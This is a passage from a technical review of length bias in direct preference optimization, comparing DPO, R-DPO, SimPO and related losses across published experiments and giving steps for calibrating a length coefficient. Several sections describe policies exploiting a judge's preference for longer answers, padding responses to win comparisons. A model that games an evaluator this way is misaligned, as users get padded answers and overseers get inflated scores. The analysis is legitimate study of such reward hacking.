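Deleting the length term from a sum of log-odds is the same as discarding the length expert from a product of experts. The regression estimates $\phi$ from the verdicts and lets the effect level off, whereas in R-DPO the developer sets $\alpha$ by hand and the effect grows in proportion to the length gap. But both procedures remove whatever correlates with length, on the assumption that it isn't quality. Dubois and colleagues explicitly treat length as an undesirable mediator, meaning a route by which the choice of model affects the verdict and which the score should leave out.

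*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* gives a reason to doubt the assumption. It splits the win rate into desirability, which covers qualities like correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the answer and does depend on length. In its controlled experiments, length affected the verdicts through information mass, which some readers want. Suppose a model's answers to some instructions are longer because they cover an important extra case, and the judge rightly prefers them. The regression attributes part of this preference to length and removes it. If an excessive length coefficient taught a policy to leave out the extra case, its raw win rate would fall, but its length-controlled score might barely drop.

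A higher length-controlled win rate is therefore weak evidence that a length term removed only bias. Human votes are a better check. Dubois and colleagues compared win-rate rankings of 38 models with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is not quite significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07), and Arena voters may respond to surface features too. The comparison also covers models from many developers, which differ in far more than a length term.

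The correction can also miss some of the length effect. If a model's answers exceed the baseline's by a similar amount on every instruction, the length term is nearly constant, and the regression can't separate it from $q$, the quality term. A small penalty on $\phi$ then assigns most of the effect to $q$. Dubois and colleagues added the penalty to stop developers from cutting off answers on the instructions where their model does badly, which would make poor quality look like an effect of short length. The score is still open to some manipulation. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the length-controlled win rate of a single model ranged from 23 to 29 per cent depending on the length specified in the prompt. That range is larger than most of the gains from length terms.

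### Park and colleagues' experiments

Park and colleagues used a GPT-4 judge instead of this metric. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the helpful-harmless dialogues and the Reddit summaries, with and without the length term, at $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. They then sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts from each trained model, and the judge compared each answer with the preferred answer in the dataset.

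At the same $\beta$, the length term shortened the answers considerably, to not much more than the starting model's average. Win rates rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. With 256 answers, the 90 per cent confidence interval for a win rate near one half is about plus or minus 5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real change of a few points. Still, a judge that favours length would normally mark down much shorter answers, and this one did not clearly do so.

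The paper's headline result compares models whose answers were about equally long. Regularized models with a small $\beta$ had win rates close to 20 per cent higher on the dialogues and close to 15 per cent higher on the summaries than runs with $\beta = 0.5$, and both gains were significant. The length term alone does not explain these gains, because the regularized models also had a smaller $\beta$ and had moved significantly further from the reference model. A developer can shorten answers in plain DPO by raising $\beta$, but this limits everything the policy might learn from the labels. The length term lets developers keep $\beta$ small without getting long answers, and the gains at matched length measure the benefit of doing so.

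Park and colleagues also followed two runs on the dialogues for two epochs at $\beta = 0.1$. Plain DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, while its answers were rapidly getting longer. After that, its answers kept getting longer and it kept moving away from the reference model, but its win rate stopped improving. With the length term, the answers hardly got longer and the win rate rose steadily. At the end, the regularized model had a higher win rate than plain DPO, with answers almost half as long and less than 40 per cent of the KL divergence.

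Their explanation is that plain DPO quickly exploits the judge's preference for length and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. The later growth in length won no further comparisons, so the first part can't be the full explanation unless the answers' quality was falling at the same time. The second part fits the way a bias expert changes the gradient, but one pair of runs can't establish it.

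Implicit reward remained correlated with length on the models' own answers, even with the length term. Part of this correlation comes from how implicit reward is calculated, but a shorter average answer does not prove that the policy's implicit reward no longer favors length.

One of the paper's examples illustrates the padding. A user who needed to move couches and beds asked whether anyone can drive a rental truck. Plain DPO produced a long paragraph that ended with a remark about plastic packaging and the environment. The regularized model gave a two-sentence answer that a driver's licence is needed, though it added an oddly exact requirement of 2.5 years of driving experience. Park and colleagues picked their examples from cases the regularized model won.

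In a small additional test, they trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. The length term made little difference. The average answer shrank from 276 to 269 tokens, and the score on MT-Bench, where a judge rates answers to 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10, rose from 6.48 to 6.50.

### R-DPO on larger models

Meng and colleagues compared R-DPO with DPO and SimPO on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using two versions of each model. For the "Base" version, they fine-tuned the raw model on example conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback. For the "Instruct" version, they started from the developer's instruction-tuned model, had it answer each prompt five times, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst answers as a new pair. They tuned each method's settings separately. Each cell in the table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval in per cent,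 then the average answer length.

| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 / 1,477 | 17.4 / 1,335 | 21.5 / 1,868 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 / 1,808 | 27.3 / 1,784 | 32.1 / 2,193 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 / 1,585 | 17.6 / 1,529 | 22.0 / 1,795 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 / 1,883 | 41.1 / 1,854 | 44.7 / 1,825 |

R-DPO's answers were shorter than DPO's in all four cases, but mostly by only 1 to 4 per cent. Its win rate was higher in three of the four, and by 0.75 points on average. The raw win rates have a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.4 points, so only the gain on Mistral-Base stands out. The labels in UltraFeedback favour longer answers, which might explain that gain, but Llama-3-Base was trained on the same dataset and did slightly worse with the length term. When Meng and colleagues later relabelled the pairs for Llama-3-Instruct with a stronger reward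 model, both methods improved and the difference disappeared (48.2 per cent for DPO and 48.0 for R-DPO).

Liu, Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models, each in two versions, and added SamPO and their own LD-DPO. Here the second number in each cell is the average answer length in tokens.

| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B Base | 6.7 / 266 | 7.6 / 198 | 7.3 / 246 | 8.8 / 259 | 10.4 / 208 |
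| Llama2-13B Chat | 25.5 / 487 | 26.3 / 461 | 26.4 / 471 | 26.1 / 484 | 28.2 / 449 |
| Llama3-8B Base | 12.6 / 235 | 12.2 / 155 | 10.0 / 194 | 14.6 / 200 | 16.8 / 144 |
| Llama3-8B Instruct | 40.2 / 393 | 41.1 / 318 | 39.1 / 374 | 40.8 / 368 | 44.0 / 308 |
| Qwen2-7B Base | 10.2 / 204 | 8.8 / 168 | 12.1 / 181 | 10.9 / 187 | 12.1 / 155 |
| Qwen2-7B Instruct | 35.6 / 437 | 38.9 / 365 | 35.1 / 430 | 37.1 / 399 | 40.9 / 356 |

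R-DPO shortened answers by 5 to 34 per cent in these runs, much more than in those of Meng and colleagues. Across the two tables, it gave shorter answers than DPO in all ten rows and a higher length-controlled win rate in seven. The average gain in win rate is 0.7 points. R-DPO therefore reliably shortens answers, but its improvement in quality at equal length is small and uncertain.

On MT-Bench, which has no length correction, R-DPO scored lower than DPO in five of the six settings. The judge may underrate short answers, or R-DPO's shorter answers may have lost something useful. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and the length-controlled win rate avoids the problem only because its correction is based on the first.

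LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate in every setting and cut the length of DPO's answers by 8 to almost 40 per cent. The comparison favoured it, though, because Liu, Bai and colleagues tried ten values of its discount factor but only one fixed setting each for R-DPO and SimPO. Using a single setting may also explain why SimPO beat DPO in only three of these six settings, after beating it by 4 to 6 points in all four of Meng and colleagues' settings. Liu, Bai and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback's own answers, whereas Meng and colleagues used new answers from the model itself.

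Another experiment on Llama3-8B Instruct separates the effects of long preferred answers and long rejected ones. Compared with DPO, applying LD-DPO's discount only to preferred answers shortened the output by 41 tokens, and applying it only to rejected answers shortened it by 42. Applying it to both shortened the output by 85 tokens, close to the sum of the two. So the lengthening under DPO doesn't come only from raising the probability of long preferred answers, as Liu, Bai and colleagues had suggested in their analysis of the loss.

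### Repeated rounds of training

The length term made its biggest difference when developers trained in several rounds. Liu, Zhou and colleagues started from OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. In each round after the first, the current model generated new pairs of answers, a large reward model labelled them, and the current model served as the next reference model. Each round's increase in answer length therefore carried over into the next. They applied the length term only from the second round on.

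| After three rounds | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without length term | 45.5 | 57.6 | about 5,600 | 6.41 | 18.1 |
| With length term | 50.5 | 50.3 | 2,045 | 7.02 | 20.7 |

Without the length term, the answers became almost three times as long as GPT-4's, with meaningless repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning, but they still won more raw comparisons on AlpacaEval. With the term, the length stayed close to the baseline's 2,049, so correcting for length hardly affects that model's score. The 45.5 per cent for the model trained without the term is much less certain. If nearly all of its answers were far longer than the baseline's, the regression had to extrapolate to equal lengths from comparisons between answers of very different lengths.

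The other two benchmarks therefore matter more here. The regularized model did better on both MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions scored without a length correction in this comparison. This is better evidence of a real gain in quality than anything in the single-round experiments, because the shorter answers won without an adjustment in their favor. However, a model trained with only one stage of ordinary DPO scored 22.1 on Arena-Hard, higher than either multi-round model, so the length term recovered only part of what the extra rounds had lost on those questions.

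### Length normalization tested by itself

When Meng and colleagues removed length normalization from SimPO, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent on Mistral-Base and from 32.1 to 19.1 per cent on Mistral-Instruct. The average answer length grew from 1,868 to 2,345 on Mistral-Base but shrank from 2,193 to 2,067 on Mistral-Instruct, so length can't account for the 13-point loss there. These results show that SimPO, which has no reference model, needs length normalization, but not whether normalization also helps a loss that has one.

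Even the size of the effect is in doubt. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), SimPO without length normalization scored 30.5 per cent on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 42.4 on Llama3-8B-Instruct, only about 2 points below what Meng and colleagues report for full SimPO on the same models. Scores from the two papers aren't strictly comparable, since plain DPO scored 20.3 per cent on the Mistral model in the newer paper and 26.8 in the older one.

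Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The SimPO value was similar to that of the model before preference training. They interpret a high correlation as a tendency to exploit length. Yet DPO's answers were shorter than SimPO's in three of the four settings, including Mistral-Base, where they averaged 1,477 against 1,868. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't fully reflect output length. It describes the probability per token of given answers, while the length of a new answer depends on when the model ends it.

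The SimPO paper says that SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, and offers this as another sign that SimPO doesn't exploit length. On Mistral-Instruct, however, the length-controlled rate is lower, at 32.1 per cent against 34.8 per cent. The comparison mainly shows whether SimPO's answers are shorter than the baseline's. SimPO's average answer length on Mistral-Instruct is 2,193, above the baseline's 2,049, while its averages in the other three settings are below the baseline's.

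Adding the division to DPO gives LN-DPO, which tests length normalization in a loss with a reference model. Meng and colleagues got mixed results. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1 to 21.0 per cent on Mistral-Base but fell from 26.8 to 21.7 per cent on Mistral-Instruct. They point out that preferred answers were clearly longer than rejected ones in the Mistral-Base data, but similar in length in the Mistral-Instruct data. This suggests that length normalization helps when the data is skewed by length. That is a little surprising, because the division leaves the annotators' preference for length in the labels. But it also makes it harder for the policy to fit that preference through many small per-token changes, which may be why it helped.

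Zhao, Winata and colleagues ran a cleaner test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they added division by length to DPO, they searched for a new $\beta$ and kept the learning rate and other settings fixed, so a badly scaled $\beta$ can't explain the result. The average answer length fell about 10 per cent, from 2,169 to 1,942. The raw win rate hardly moved (42.3 and 42.4 per cent), while the length-controlled win rate rose from 41.9 to 44.3 per cent. With Llama3-70B as the judge, the length-controlled rate rose from 57.8 to 61.4 per cent. They then removed the division from RainbowPO, their combination of several improvements to DPO. The average answer length rose from 1,878 to 2,108, and the length-controlled win rate fell by 6.0 points. The raw win rate fell by 5.5 points, even though longer answers normally have an advantage on that measure.

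Dividing by length doesn't help every variant of DPO. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) weights each token based on the model's attention. Adding length normalization to that loss significantly worsened scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, possibly because the division makes the effective $\beta$ smaller.

### Use in recent open models

Length-normalized DPO has remained a common choice for open models, from *Tulu 3* in 2024 to *Limite 1B* in November 2026. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls it the OLMo setting. That study trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 24,000 pairs with the usual $\beta = 5$, after dropping every pair in which either text reached 2,048 tokens. It tracked the loss on held-out pairs, which helps in choosing a learning rate but doesn't measure how long the model's answers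 are.

*Olmo 3* reports that length control during DPO substantially reduced the average length of the Instruct model's answers. The developers accepted some loss of performance to make the answers more concise and usable. They describe this as a trade, which fits the reading of a length term as a penalty on tokens better than its reading as a correction for bias. The length control probably includes filtering the data, since *Olmo 3* also describes the length bias of its unfiltered pairs. In the pairs that came from a heuristic instead of an AI judge, the 80th percentile of the length difference was 564 tokens. The shorter answers therefore can't be attributed to the normalized loss alone. The developers also found that concise answers after preference training can improve the results of later reinforcement learning, which a win rate measured straight after DPO would not show.

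## How much depends on the coefficient

R-DPO's length coefficient $\alpha$ is measured in log-odds per token, so its effect depends on how many tokens longer one answer is than the other. Summaries of 40 and 60 tokens differ by 20 tokens. Answers of 400 and 600 tokens have the same length ratio but differ by 200, so the same $\alpha$ has ten times the effect on the predicted log-odds. If a different tokenizer splits the same text into 20 per cent more tokens, $\alpha$ must be about 17 per cent lower to have the same effect. The effect on the trained policy also depends on $\alpha/\beta$, so an $\alpha$ that works with one $\beta$ may be far too strong with a smaller one.

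### Checking a value against the labels

Each value of $\alpha$ implies a prediction of how often annotators will prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers. The table shows the length expert's predictions as percentages.

| Extra tokens | $\alpha = 0.005$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ | $\alpha = 0.02$ | $\alpha = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52 | 55 | 60 | 73 |
| 100 | 62 | 73 | 88 | 99.3 |
| 300 | 82 | 95 | 99.8 | over 99.9 |
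| 1,000 | 99.3 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

A coefficient of 0.005 looks mild when two equally good answers differ in length by 100 tokens, but at a difference of 1,000 tokens it implies that annotators choose the shorter one less than 1% of the time.

The MultiPref labels show no such trend. The table splits Ferrara and colleagues' totals into separate ranges of relative length to get approximate win rates. It compares these with the length expert's predictions, assuming the shorter answer has 200 tokens.

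| Longer answer's length relative to the shorter | Longer answer wins | Gap in tokens | Prediction, $\alpha = 0.005$ | Prediction, $\alpha = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 65 per cent | 50 to 100 | 56 to 62 | 73 to 88 |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 71 per cent | 100 to 200 | 62 to 73 | 88 to 98 |
| 2 to 3 times | 74 per cent | 200 to 400 | 73 to 88 | 98 to over 99.9 |
| Over 3 times | 74 per cent | over 400 | over 88 | over 99.9 |

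The win rate rises a little, then levels off at about twice the length. A coefficient of 0.005 is slightly too weak for small length gaps and too strong for large ones, while 0.02 is too strong everywhere. Capping the length gap would be a simple fix. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and a cap of 200 tokens, the length expert's probability for the longer answer would never exceed 73 per cent.

Even these win rates probably overstate the bias, because some of the longer answers were actually better and the figures leave out the 26 per cent of judgments that were ties.

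### The published values

The R-DPO paper gives more than one value for the coefficient. The table lists those values and the ones in two later papers that used the method.

| Experiment | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, dialogues, answer lengths | 0.01 |
| Dialogues, win rates | 0, 0.005, 0.01 |
| Dialogues, two-epoch run | 0, 0.1 |
| Summaries, answer lengths | 0.05 |
| Summaries, win rates | 0, 0.2, 0.5 |
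| Summaries, plots of implicit reward | 0, 0.02, 0.05 |
| Phi-2 on UltraFeedback | 0, 0.05 |
| Meng and colleagues, search range for R-DPO | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 |
| Ferrara and colleagues, MultiPref | 0.005, 0.02 |

The values of 0.2 and 0.5 for the summaries are probably typos for 0.02 and 0.05. The same passage mentions a $\beta$ of 0.01, although the models in that experiment had $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The 0.1 in the two-epoch run may be a similar typo, or Park and colleagues may have used a stronger penalty there.

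The remaining values, 0.01 for the dialogues and 0.05 for the summaries, differ by a factor of five but correct a typical pair by almost the same amount, because answer length varies more in the dialogues. Its standard deviation is about 74 tokens there and 14 in the summaries. If the two lengths in a pair were independent, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 104 tokens in the dialogues and 19 in the summaries. With gaps of that size, the longer answer has a 74 per cent chance of being preferred under the dialogue coefficient and a 72 per cent chance under the summary coefficient.

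Ferrara and colleagues call 0.02 the published strength of R-DPO. The original paper uses this value for summaries, which average under 40 tokens, while answers to MultiPref prompts average about 300. To keep the correction the same for the same relative difference in length, the coefficient has to be divided by about eight, which gives 0.0025. The same conversion turns 0.05, the other value for summaries, into 0.006, and 0.01, the value for dialogues, into 0.0026. All three results are close to the 0.005 that Ferrara and colleagues used for their main comparison.

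The smallest $\alpha$ that Meng and colleagues tried was 0.05, which gives the longer answer a probability of more than 99 per cent of winning when the gap is 100 tokens. At the start of training, all four values they tried therefore have nearly the same effect on such pairs, giving almost no weight to a longer winner and full weight to a shorter one. Meng and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ together with a $\beta$ of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, so $\alpha/\beta$ was never below 0.5. If the labels in their data resemble those in MultiPref, the range contained no well-calibrated value.

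This limits what one can conclude from R-DPO's small gains in their comparison. In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same training settings and also reported the best-tuned version of each method. R-DPO's length-controlled win rate was 2.7 points above DPO's on Mistral-Base, the setting whose training pairs had a strong length bias, and 0.2 to 0.4 points below it in the other three. Neither paper shows how R-DPO would do with a coefficient ten times smaller.

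### R-DPO and SamPO on MultiPref

The most informative test of the coefficient comes from the baseline runs of Ferrara and colleagues, whose own method learns the strength of the bias. They trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first trained each reference model to imitate the answers that most annotators preferred. They then ran each method with three random seeds, $\beta = 0.1$ and 1,000 steps of 32 judgments. They set R-DPO's coefficient to $\alpha = 0.005$. SamPO, which computes the margin from equal numbers of tokens, has no such coefficient.

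To measure the remaining preference for length, they held out about 3,000 judgments and checked whether the trained policy's margin $u$ favoured the annotator's choice. The held-out gap is the accuracy on pairs where one answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, minus the accuracy on pairs closer in length. A policy that has learned to favour length is especially accurate on the first kind, because annotators chose the longer answer in 73 per cent of those pairs. The margin does not include R-DPO's length term, so the gap measures the policy after the length expert is removed.

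The table gives the gap in percentage points. The next-to-last column shows how much of DPO's lengthening the method removed, so a negative figure means the answers were longer than DPO's. The judge is a small reward model whose scores are comparable only within one base model.

| Model and method | Average tokens | Held-out gap | Lengthening removed | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, reference | 288.6 | – | – | −1.34 |
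| Qwen 0.5B, DPO | 384.5 | 12.6 | – | −0.66 |
| Qwen 0.5B, R-DPO | 310.8 | −4.0 | 77 per cent | −0.74 |
| Qwen 0.5B, SamPO | 420.9 | 8.8 | −38 per cent | −0.76 |
| Llama 8B, reference | 309.7 | – | – | 4.85 |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 378.2 | 9.5 | – | 6.52 |
| Llama 8B, R-DPO | 317.4 | −3.8 | 89 per cent | 5.73 |
| Llama 8B, SamPO | 382.8 | 6.1 | −7 per cent | 6.70 |

R-DPO removed most of the lengthening, but its gap became negative. The policy had begun to favour shorter answers on pairs where annotators usually favoured longer ones. That fits the labels, because a coefficient of 0.005 overcorrects relative to them once the length gap passes about 200 tokens.

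Average length alone would have suggested the opposite diagnosis, because R-DPO's answers were still 22 tokens longer than the reference model's with Qwen and 8 tokens longer with Llama. A developer who looked only at length might have raised $\alpha$. The two measures also give different results for SamPO, which reduced the held-out gap by about a third but produced answers clearly longer than DPO's with Qwen and about as long with Llama. Ferrara and colleagues cut off all answers at 512 tokens, which probably hides part of the lengthening under DPO and SamPO.

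The judge's scores are harder to interpret because they tend to rise with length. With Llama, methods with longer answers always scored higher, so R-DPO may have scored below DPO only because its answers were 61 tokens shorter. But R-DPO scored 0.88 above the reference model with answers only 8 tokens longer, which suggests that training improved the answers in ways other than length. With Qwen, the scores of DPO and R-DPO were too close to tell apart.

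### Is zero the right gap?

An unbiased policy need not have a held-out gap of zero, although Ferrara and colleagues treat a zero gap as the sign of one. Suppose that in every pair one answer is better by 1 log-odds, that the better answer is the longer one half of the time, and that annotators add 1 log-odds for an answer that is much longer. A policy that always picks the better answer matches 73 per cent of labels when the lengths are similar. When the lengths differ a lot, it matches 88 per cent if the better answer is longer and 50 per cent if it is shorter, or 69 per cent on average. Its gap is therefore −4 points, although length does not affect its choices. If better answers tended to be longer, the gap could be positive.

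This hardly matters for the Qwen model. DPO's accuracy on pairs of similar length was only 52 per cent, so the policy had learned very little about quality, and the effect in the example would shrink to less than a point. R-DPO's gap of −4.0 on Qwen therefore indicates overcorrection. Llama may have learned more about quality, so its gap of −3.8 is weaker evidence of overcorrection.

In both models, a straight line between DPO's gap at $\alpha = 0$ and R-DPO's at 0.005 crosses zero slightly below 0.004. Two points can't show that the relationship is linear, but the estimate is a reasonable value to try next on this dataset.

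### What happened at 0.02

Ferrara and colleagues also ran R-DPO with $\alpha = 0.02$, using one seed and only the smaller model. The table compares this run with others that started from the same reference model, whose answers averaged 294.6 tokens. The DPO figures are averages over three seeds.

| $\alpha$ | Average tokens | Accuracy, similar lengths | Accuracy, different lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
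| 0 (DPO) | 385.4 | 52.1 per cent | 64.0 per cent |
| 0.005 | 309.7 | 51.7 per cent | 46.9 per cent |
| 0.02 | 137.8 | 46.7 per cent | 28.7 per cent |

The policy's answers shrank to less than half the length of the reference model's. Ferrara and colleagues say that the policy preferred the shorter answer two times in three, but the true share is probably higher. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would be right in about 27 per cent of the pairs with different lengths, and the policy was right in 28.7 per cent. Unless the policy was worse than chance at identifying when annotators would choose the longer answer, it must have picked the shorter one almost every time. Its accuracy fell below one half even on pairs of similar length. The judge scored its answers at −1.49, below the −1.15 for the reference model, which had no preference training. Some of that drop may come from the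 judge's bias toward longer answers.

The push on the policy at the start of training helps explain the collapse. If the longer answer wins 73 per cent of pairs, the average push towards length is $0.73 - \sigma(\alpha D)$. For a gap of 200 tokens:

| $\alpha$ | Initial push towards length | Margin for the longer answer at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −0.25 | −3 |

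With $\alpha = 0.02$, the initial push towards shorter answers is about as strong as DPO's push towards longer ones. But DPO's push stops when the margin for the longer answer reaches 1, while the push towards shorter answers continues until that margin reaches −3. The policy therefore has to change much more before the push stops, and the same training shortens answers by 157 tokens, whereas DPO lengthened them by 91.

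This collapse is hard to reconcile with the older experiments. Park and colleagues used 0.05 for Phi-2 with the same $\beta$ of 0.1, and Meng and colleagues searched only values of 0.05 and above, yet in both cases R-DPO's answers were mostly just slightly shorter than DPO's. According to the loss formula, these coefficients should have shortened answers more than 0.02 did. The models, training data and amount of training all differed, and the code may have too. Until someone repeats the runs under the same conditions, the collapse at 0.02 is best treated as a warning about one small model rather than a threshold. A coefficient copied from a paper may also behave differently in another codebase, even if the answers are equally long.

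### The target margin in SimPO

SimPO has no $\alpha$, but it has two other numbers set by hand, $\beta$ and the target margin $\gamma$. The margin is in log-odds, and dividing it by $\beta$ gives how much the preferred answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected answer's. The table shows the settings Meng and colleagues chose, and its last column converts $\gamma/\beta$ into a ratio of typical token probabilities.

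| Setting | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma/\beta$ | Required probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, relabelled data | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

The last row has the largest $\gamma$ but the second-smallest requirement per token, so $\gamma$ is as hard to compare across settings as $\alpha$ is. Meng and colleagues suggest that values between 0.5 and 1.5 are generally good, but they chose 0.3 and 1.6 for the Mistral models. These are also the lowest and highest values they tried, so the best values may lie outside the range they tried.

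Removing the margin hurt Mistral-Base much more than Mistral-Instruct. On Mistral-Base, setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the length-controlled win rate from 21.5 to 16.8 per cent and the Arena-Hard win rate from 16.6 to 11.7 per cent. On Mistral-Instruct, the same scores fell only from 32.1 to 30.9 and from 21.0 to 20.5. The tuned margin for Mistral-Instruct was only 0.3, so the smaller loss is unsurprising. Adding a constant margin to DPO barely changed the length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Base (15.1 to 15.2 per cent) and lowered it on Mistral-Instruct (26.8 to 23.0).

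A larger $\gamma$ also made SimPO's score differences agree more often with held-out labels, but the win rate rose and then fell. Meng and colleagues found that a large margin reduces the average log-probability of the preferred answers and can eventually make the model degenerate. Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing $\gamma$. Overall accuracy would also mislead a developer choosing $\alpha$, because if the labels are biased towards longer answers, a policy with the same bias scores higher.

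Jang and colleagues describe SimPO as highly sensitive to $\gamma$. Their method replaces $\gamma$ with a margin that varies by pair, computed by a network trained to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. With length normalization, the method's length-controlled win rate was 2.2 to 4.8 points lower than tuned SimPO's in three of four settings and 1.6 points higher in the fourth. A well-chosen constant evidently helps, but finding it takes extra training runs.

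The learning rate can matter more than the margin. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO on the relabelled data, raising the learning rate from $4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ increased the length-controlled win rate from 38.8 to 53.7 per cent. That gain of 14.9 points is about three times the loss from removing $\gamma$ on Mistral-Base. Comparing length terms without tuning the learning rate can therefore easily measure the effect of the learning rate instead.

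### How stable are the normalized losses?

Ahrabian and colleagues asked what a developer who can do only a few training runs should expect. They trained Phi-3 Medium on preference pairs about safety and helpfulness, then tested it on prompts from a different dataset with similar aims. A reward model scored the answers, which were limited to 256 tokens. For each loss, they varied the number of epochs, the learning rate and the loss's own settings. They tried five values of $\beta$ for DPO, six for LN-DPO, and 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO.

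The table gives the results for each method's best run. KL divergence here is a sum over the whole answer, so it tends to be lower for shorter answers.

| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward-model score | 1.6 | 0.3 per cent higher | 2.7 per cent higher |
| Average tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 55 | 41 | 44 |

At their best, the three methods produced answers of almost the same quality, but the normalized losses used fewer tokens. SimPO's best answers beat DPO's in only 51.1 per cent of direct comparisons. Even that slight lead may come partly from the search, since the best of many runs tends to look better than the best of a few.

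The methods differed more when they weren't at their best settings. DPO's scores varied widely, especially with a small $\beta$, and many of its runs barely improved on the starting model. LN-DPO and SimPO scored higher on average across the search and varied less. When Ahrabian and colleagues compared the runs at each method's 75th percentile, DPO's win rate against SimPO was 44.3 per cent, down from 47.5 per cent for the best runs. The length advantage also shrank with worse settings. Among the top quarter of runs, LN-DPO produced more very long answers than DPO.

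Part of the difference in stability must come from the search ranges, because scores usually vary more over a wider range. The largest $\beta$ for DPO was 50 times the smallest, compared with 3.5 times for LN-DPO and 2.5 times for SimPO. Ahrabian and colleagues say they extended each range until the scores levelled off or became extremely variable, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. They also didn't test R-DPO, so the study can't show whether a normalized loss is easier to tune than one with an explicit $\alpha$.

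They recommend starting with SimPO because it is robust and gives shorter answers, with $\beta$ of 1.0 or 1.5 and $\gamma$ near 1.2. LN-DPO came second in most of their experiments. It keeps the reference model, which they see as a reason to choose it when drifting far from the starting model could harm other abilities. They found SimPO fairly insensitive to $\gamma$, which conflicts with Jang and colleagues' description. The two papers used different models and scores, and a reward model's average score may change less with $\gamma$ than a win rate against a strong baseline does.

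Length affects the choice of $\beta$ in these losses too. Most of the best LN-DPO runs had a $\beta$ between 1 and 2, well below the 5 that *Tulu 3* and *Olmo 3* use. But the weights per token are similar, since a $\beta$ of 1 to 2 gives 0.01 to 0.02 in a 100-token answer and a $\beta$ of 5 gives 0.0125 in a 400-token answer. Ahrabian and colleagues likewise suspect that a lower $\beta$ worked better for SimPO because their training answers differed in length from those of Meng and colleagues.

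### Choosing and checking a value

No published $\alpha$ is safe to copy, but a developer can find a reasonable one with a few counts and training runs.

1. Group the training pairs by their length gap in tokens and count how often the longer answer wins in each group. Convert each win rate to log-odds and divide by the group's average gap. If the quotient falls steadily as the gap grows, as it probably would in MultiPref, a cap on the gap will fit the labels better than any single coefficient.
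2. Decide how much of the preference for longer answers is bias. The quotient is normally an upper limit for $\alpha$, unless brevity is a goal in itself.
3. Work out $\sigma(\alpha D)$ for a typical gap and for one of the largest gaps in the data. If either prediction is far above the observed win rate, lower $\alpha$ or cap the gap. In MultiPref, log-odds of 1 at a gap of 200 tokens give a starting value of 0.005, which the held-out gap suggests is slightly too high.
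4. Fix $\beta$ and the learning rate, then train with zero, half the starting value, the full value and double. Use more than one seed for the promising values. A grid in steps of ten is too coarse, since a fourfold increase was enough to ruin the Qwen model.
5. Measure held-out accuracy from the policy's margin without the length term, separately for pairs of similar and different length. A clearly negative gap or a loss of accuracy on pairs of similar length means that $\alpha$ is probably too large. A large positive gap means that the policy still favours length, unless the longer answers really are better.
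6. Generate answers with a token limit high enough that few of them reach it, and compare quality between answers of about the same length. A judge that likes long answers will otherwise punish the correction itself. Someone should also read the answers that became much shorter, because neither the average length nor the held-out gap reveals whether the missing text was padding.

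## Can the data set the coefficient?

Choosing $\alpha$ by hand takes several training runs, and the developer still has to guess how much of the annotators' preference for longer answers is bias. Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), the method of Ferrara and colleagues, instead makes $\alpha$ trainable and learns it from the preference labels. The learned values are plausible, but they depend partly on the training setup, because preference labels can't separate a bias that all annotators share from a real difference in quality.

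### A bias parameter trained with the policy

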